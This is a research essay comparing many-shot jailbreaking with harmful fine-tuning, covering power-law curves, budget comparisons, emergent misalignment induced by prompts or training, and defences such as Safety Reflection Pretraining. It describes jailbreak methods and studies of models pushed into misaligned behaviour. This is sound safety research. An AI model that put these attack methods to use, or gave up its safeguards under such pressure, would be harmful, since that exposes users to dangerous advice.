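Similar curves would be better evidence of a shared mechanism if power laws were hard to produce. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows how easily they arise from averaging. It concerns attacks that repeat the attempt without adding examples, and it starts from an apparent contradiction. If each attempt on a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is

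(1 − p)^N

which falls exponentially. Yet the average over many questions follows a power law.

The explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. This is a power law with an exponent of 1 for large N, although every question in the average follows an exponential. The table compares the average with two single questions.

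| Attempts | Failure rate, p = 0.1 | Failure rate, p = 0.01 | Average, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

After N attempts, the remaining failures come mostly from questions with p below about 1/N. These make up about 1/N of all questions, so the average failure rate falls as 1/N.

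More generally, if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b, and the paper proves that the converse also holds under mild conditions. The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard questions the test set contains. The results for Llama 3 8B support the theory. The attack eventually succeeded on every test prompt, so there was no tail of very hard ones, and the curve fell faster than any power law. *Escaping Alignment* argues that difficulty follows a log-normal distribution, in which very hard questions are rarer, and that the exponent therefore changes gradually as the number of attempts grows.

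The same mathematics could apply to shots. Suppose that the NLL on each question approaches its floor as e^(−rn), where n is the number of shots and the rate r differs between questions. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap above the floor is

(1 − e^(−n)) / n

which is very close to 1/n after a few shots. If the density of slow questions is proportional to r^(b−1), the exponent is b. This would reconcile the Bayesian law, in which the NLL eventually approaches its floor exponentially, with the power laws that Anil and colleagues measured. It would also explain why exponents vary, since a dataset with more stubborn questions would have a flatter curve.

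Fine-tuning curves can also be power laws that come from averaging exponentials. On a squared-error loss, gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each error shrinks exponentially, but the average over directions is a power law if the curvatures have a suitable spread. The exponent depends on that spread, which need not be related to the mix of questions that produces a shot curve. Prompting and fine-tuning could therefore share a mechanism but have different exponents, or have equal exponents by coincidence.

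Researchers could check part of this by plotting the NLL for each question separately instead of averaging across questions. If the individual curves are exponentials with different rates, the power law comes from the mix of questions in the test set. If each curve is a power law with roughly the same exponent, the explanation must be in how the model uses its examples.

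## The same examples in the prompt and in training

Different mechanisms can produce similar curves, so a more informative test is to give a model the same examples, once in the prompt and once through fine-tuning, and compare its behavior. The budget account predicts that prompting and fine-tuning have the same effects when their budgets are equal. To test this, a researcher must first decide what counts as the budget.

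### What an equal budget could mean

The simplest choice is to count examples. Counting tokens also accounts for the length of each example and for repeated passes over the data. Counting compute also includes the extra work of training. In a model with N weights, processing a token takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations, while training on it takes roughly 6N because the gradient must also be calculated.

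A researcher could instead measure the effect on the model. One option is the change in the log odds of the harmful behaviour. Another is how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model on a whole range of questions. The usual formula for this divergence is

D = Σ p_new ln(p_new / p_old)

where the sum runs over the possible answers to a question, and the researcher averages D over the questions.

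These measures can easily conflict. In an invented example, one attacker writes a prompt with 128 shots of 125 tokens each, and another trains the model for five passes on ten examples of the same length. On a harmful yes-or-no question, the prompt raises the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 50%, and the training raises it to 20%. On nine unrelated questions, the prompt leaves the probability of "yes" at 50%, but the training raises it to 95%.

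| Measure | Prompt | Training run | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 128 | 10 | Prompt |
| Tokens processed | 16,000 | 6,250 | Prompt |
| Compute, for one question | 32,000 N | 37,500 N | Training |
| Change in log odds of the harmful answer | 4.6 | 3.2 | Prompt |
| Average divergence over ten questions | 0.16 | 0.49 | Training |

The compute figures also depend on how many questions the attacker asks. Unless the developer stores the intermediate results, the model has to read the whole prompt again for each question, so by the second question, processing the prompt has taken more compute than the training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on equal data because they use compute at different stages, which makes equal compute hard to define.

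Measuring the effect avoids this difficulty. But if a researcher matches the routes on one question, the routes agree on that question by definition, so the researcher needs other questions to test the budget account.

The number of examples doesn't determine the strength of fine-tuning either. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 0.03 times its earlier value, which removed 76.5% of the emergent misalignment but kept 97.7% of performance on the training task.

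The context window limits the number of examples in a prompt but not the number used in training. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), a study of prompts with worked reasoning, a geometry example can be about 30 times as long as a short banking query. A prompt can typically hold at most a few hundred such examples, and the study tested no more than 128.

Training can also go over its data many times. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 50 passes and, as the nearest equivalent in prompts, repeated the examples up to 16 times. Putting more than one copy in the prompt made the results worse, partly because the copies took up room that new examples could have used. A second pass in training is therefore not equivalent to a second copy in the prompt, and a comparison that matches the two methods on tokens processed will favour fine-tuning.

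### Ordinary tasks

Early comparisons disagreed about whether examples work better in the prompt or in training. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that the two approaches generalise similarly, though results varied a lot with model size and the number of examples. Longer context windows then let researchers put much larger datasets in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried this on tasks including translation into languages with little available text. They also tested parity, where the model reads a string of 20 ones and zeros and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit.

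*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning for classifying short texts from five datasets, which had between 6 and 151 categories. In a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token context window, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. When examples were scarce, prompting generally beat fine-tuning with LoRA. Training all the weights gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. On the dataset with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

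Part of this gap may come from the set-up. The fine-tuned models chose a category using a separate output layer that had to be trained on the examples, while the prompted models could use their existing knowledge of what the category names mean.

Bertsch and colleagues also found that accuracy with long prompts hardly fell when each example could attend only to its neighbours, provided that the test question could still attend to all of them. They suggest that the model mostly looks up relevant examples rather than combining the whole set into one rule. This would be a difference between prompting and fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model has no examples to look up. Lookup could explain why examples about discrimination failed to produce answers about deception on Claude 2.0. It doesn't explain as well why varied examples succeeded when none of them were about deception.

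Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest set of matched curves in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using the same pool of examples for prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, they tried several numbers of shots up to 100 and reported the best result. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

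| Model | Prompting, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Prompting, about 150 examples | Fine-tuning, about 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.2 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64.6 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 72.6 |

Prompting is ahead with 30 examples and fine-tuning is ahead with about 150, so the curves cross. This contradicts the strict budget account, in which a training example is always worth c shots. On that account, the fine-tuning curve would be the shot curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, and a steadily rising curve cannot cross a shifted copy of itself.

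The looser form of the account, which lets c change during training, also fits these results poorly. It implies that some number of shots would bring the 9B model to 69.7%, but the model's accuracy with prompts stayed at about 57% however many examples were available. Fine-tuning seems to reach a higher maximum accuracy than prompting, as well as improving at a different rate. A model that handles long prompts better might not level off so early, since Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 72.8% to 76.6% with prompts alone. Accuracy can also level off while the NLL is still falling.

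The value of a training example varies between tasks. On parity, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings right with 100 shots. Gemma 2 27B got only about 2% right with 300 shots, but fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised that to 100%. In translation from Kurdish and another low-resource language into English, fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the model already has most of the skill it needs to translate, and that a small amount of training can damage that skill.

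This explanation does not easily fit safety training, which a few examples can undo even though the model already knows how to give harmful answers. The difference may be that the model already translates into English nearly as well as it can, so further training can improve little, whereas a model that refuses behaves very differently from how the attacker wants.

Bornschein and colleagues also combined fine-tuning with prompting by training on prompts that contained examples and supplying examples again at test time. With about 150 examples, the 9B model reached 78.7%, well above either method alone. If fine-tuning merely duplicated the effect of examples in the prompt, supplying the same data again there should have added little. But the combined training also gave the model practice in using examples, which may account for some of the gain.

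### Is NLL a fair measure for both routes?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that researchers can't compare the routes by raw NLL, because the two models have different weights and read different text before the answer. They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages defined by grammar rules that generate strings of symbols. They therefore knew which strings were correct and that no model had seen the languages before.

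As the number of examples grew, NLL fell for both correct strings and strings with small errors. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning roughly what the strings look like, without learning the grammar. The researchers instead tested how well NLL separates correct strings from strings with a single error, and reported the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

The same problem arises with harmful answers, whose NLL can fall because the model has learned their style. A similar solution would be to score a harmful answer relative to a refusal of the same request. For yes-or-no questions, the log odds already compare the two answers this way.

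Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, raised every model's AUROC above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 examples gave much more varied results, with average AUROCs ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. In some families, larger models learned better from prompts, but size made little difference to fine-tuning. On related languages with some rules changed, fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

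Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings were easy to predict with prompting and with fine-tuning. The correlation between the two methods' NLLs was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. If both methods were approaching the same solution, the correlation should rise, since two perfect learners would give each string the same probability. The result suggests that prompting and fine-tuning start with similar predictions and then learn the language in different ways. However, the models had no instruction training, and the task involved no safety training to undo.

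### Drawing conclusions from the same facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from a training set in its prompt with what it could infer after fine-tuning on the same set, usually for 200 to 1,000 steps. For each test question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The facts were fictional, and most used nonsense words, so the model could not already know the answers.

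| Test | Training material | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fictional celebrity from a description, after seeing the name first | 3,600 examples | Near 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Reverse a comparison between nonsense words | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Weaker | Somewhat better |
| Draw the conclusion of a syllogism | 69 examples | Above chance | Much better |
| Infer the properties of a category from its parent category | 2,200 short documents | Poor | Hardly any better |

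On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names. More training of the same kind would probably have strengthened this tendency, so too little training doesn't explain the failure.

Prompting didn't have more data than fine-tuning, either. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts seemed to confuse the model.

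Changing the training data can close this gap. When the researchers had a model write out inferences from the training set and added them to the training data, fine-tuning improved greatly and often overtook prompting. The model could store the conclusions in its weights, but ordinary fine-tuning had not led it to draw them. The advantage of prompting also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms.

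In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt and in fine-tuning together. The task was to apply an invented procedure, similar to taking a derivative, to new combinations of mathematical expressions. Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its performance changed little as examples were added, while fine-tuning steadily improved. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern.

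Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't require a model to reverse facts or chain them together, so these results can't predict how harmful behaviour will spread. But they show that two models can see the same material and still differ widely on questions that go beyond it. Those questions matter most for harmful behaviour, because a model that misbehaves only on requests like its examples is much less dangerous than one that misbehaves everywhere.

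### Harmful examples in the prompt

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* argues that many-shot jailbreaking is a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the end of a harmful request and plotted them on a map that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The request lay among the harmful ones after one shot, moved closer to the harmless ones at 2, 4 and 8 shots, and lay among them at 16.

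We would expect a steady drift if each shot acted like a small training step, but the same drift could occur if the model gradually revised its estimate of what kind of text it was reading. Fine-tuning a model on the same 16 examples would show whether training moves the request along the same path, but the main experiments don't include this comparison.

The paper's own defence, which adds one example of a refusal to the prompt, raises a problem for its theory. In the theory, the effects of the examples add up, so the position of the refusal shouldn't matter, but it did. The 32-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without the defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the harmful request. Shen and colleagues raised the same objection about ordinary tasks.

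Afonin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) linked prompting and training more closely by showing that narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that they found that instructing the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

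Liu and colleagues then tested which features of the prompt matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of risky financial advice or of dangerous advice about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 mostly unrelated questions. They presented the same advice either as an assistant's answers to users or as documents to consult. A judge model counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

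Presenting the advice as an assistant's answers raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. When the advice was presented as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The researchers repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight examples, and the assistant format produced the higher rate every time. For finance, the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points. The gap remained when they removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. On the remaining 35 questions, the finance rates were 28.6% with assistant answers and 1.1% with documents.

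An explicit instruction could replace the format. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. So the model's response depended on whether the prompt presented the harmful text as behaviour to continue.

Supervised fine-tuning makes no such distinction, because the loss always rewards the model for reproducing the answer it is trained on. A fair comparison should therefore present the examples in the prompt as the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, a weak effect could be due to the framing and be poor evidence of how much a model can learn from a prompt.

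The effect also depended on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, at 10.9 points for finance. Liu and colleagues also screened other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5, and found no gap in several of them. By contrast, fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. The budget account would predict this difference if eight shots are too few to affect the more resistant models, but the two studies used different models and data. Testing Gemini and one of the resistant models with several hundred shots would show whether the number of shots alone explains the difference.

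Comparing rates between studies is especially risky here because measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A prompt and a training run that produced the same overall rate might therefore have quite different effects.

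### How misbehaviour spreads from the examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the pattern of misbehaviour as well as its overall level. They first asked whether a fine-tuned model behaves worst on requests that resemble its training data. For each test request, they took the activations of the original model at a middle layer and calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

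Here a is the activation vector for the request, μ is the average vector for the requests in the training data, and cos is cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil on a scale of 0 to 100. They sorted the requests by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and calculated the rank correlation between distance and average score.

The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so misbehaviour tended to decrease with distance from the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores afterwards.

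Li and colleagues then ran the same analysis on four models that they prompted to misbehave, either by putting eight evil answers in the prompt or by using a system prompt that told the model to be evil. They compared the results with those from the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. The test requests came from a random sample of 2,000 real user requests.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Eight examples in the prompt | Evil system prompt |
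|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.856 | +0.228 | −0.079 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.005 | −0.280 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | +0.773 | −0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.720 | +0.693 |
| Average correlation | −0.745 | +0.429 | −0.082 |
| Average evil score | 27.7 | 17.5 | 49.9 |

This counts against a single shared process. If the prompt acted like a weaker version of the same fine-tuning, a request that got a worse answer than another after fine-tuning should also have got a worse answer with the prompt, even if both answers were milder. A rank correlation depends only on this order, so it should have stayed near −0.745. Random variation or many zero scores could have moved it towards 0, but neither would readily produce +0.773 or +0.720.

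The main weakness of the comparison is that fine-tuning and prompting used different examples. The models were fine-tuned on insecure code, while the prompts contained evil answers to eight general questions from an earlier study of emergent misalignment. The analysis appears to measure distance from the insecure code in both cases, but ordinary requests that are far from code may be quite close to those eight questions. If misbehaviour from a prompt also fades with distance from the prompt's own examples, it could correlate positively with distance from the code.

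The experiment therefore fills only two of the four cells that a full comparison needs:

| Route | Insecure code | Evil answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.745 | Not measured |
| Examples in the prompt | Not measured | +0.429 |

If the difference comes from the data, insecure code should also give a negative correlation in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the evil answers should give a positive one. If it comes from whether the examples are in the prompt or in fine-tuning, the correlation should stay positive for prompting and negative for fine-tuning with either dataset.

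Eight shots are also far fewer than the hundreds in a long attack, or the 5,400 examples of insecure code that Schreiber and Goldstein used, and the pattern might change with more examples. A supporter of the budget account could argue that the correlation under fine-tuning is positive at first and negative later, which would be easy to check by testing the model at several points during training. The result also varies between models, since the correlation with examples in the prompt was almost exactly zero in Qwen 2.5 Coder. The scores are imprecise too, with a rank correlation of only 0.60 between GPT-5.4 and human judges.

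Li and colleagues also found large differences between models fine-tuned on different data. They extracted the direction in each model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from them raised the rate to 15.3%.

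If fine-tuning doesn't always act through the same internal direction, a prompt could at most match the effect of fine-tuning on particular data. A single persona feature would also be less likely to explain misbehaviour from both prompting and fine-tuning, although a shared feature could still matter for datasets as similar as the two kinds of advice.

The format of the data matters in fine-tuning as well as in prompts. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Liu and colleagues' change of format reduced misalignment almost to zero, but it also removed the suggestion that the model should continue the behaviour, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

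### Does one defence protect against both?

Most defences are tested against only one kind of attack, so the results can't show whether safety training makes many-shot jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning harder by the same factor, as the budget account predicts. For example, MTSA cut the success rate of the 32-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B to 28.0% and MUSE cut it to 25.0%, but the comparison didn't include harmful fine-tuning.

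*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against both, though its prompt attacks were not many-shot. The defence, Safety Reflection Pretraining, adds a short safety verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining data. The model learns to judge its own text as it writes and to stop when the verdict is "unsafe". The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in this way, and used the same format in its later safety training.

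In the prompt attacks, the researchers either searched for a string of text that makes the model comply or wrote the opening of a compliant reply for it. The new model resisted both attacks better than a model with ordinary pretraining and better than SafeLM, whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. In the fine-tuning attacks, the researchers trained the models on maths problems or on harmful questions and answers. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time on the ordinary model and SafeLM, compared with 7.0% on the new model.

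The low figure is weaker evidence for a shared resistance than it first appears, because it depended on two safeguards that only a company in control of the model can apply. The company mixed a small amount of the original safety data, such as 30 examples, into the attacker's training data, and added to each prompt a marker that triggers a safety verdict. Without these safeguards, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 0% to 20.75% after training on maths problems.

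One explanation is that a prompt has to get past the model's habit of checking its text, whereas fine-tuning can remove the habit. When the researchers taught a model the habit only after pretraining, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased it, even with the safeguards in place. The habit lasted longer when they also taught it during pretraining.

The budget account is instead that several passes of harmful fine-tuning were simply a stronger attack than either prompt. The success rates aren't enough to choose between the two explanations, because they don't show how many shots or harmful training examples it takes to break each model.
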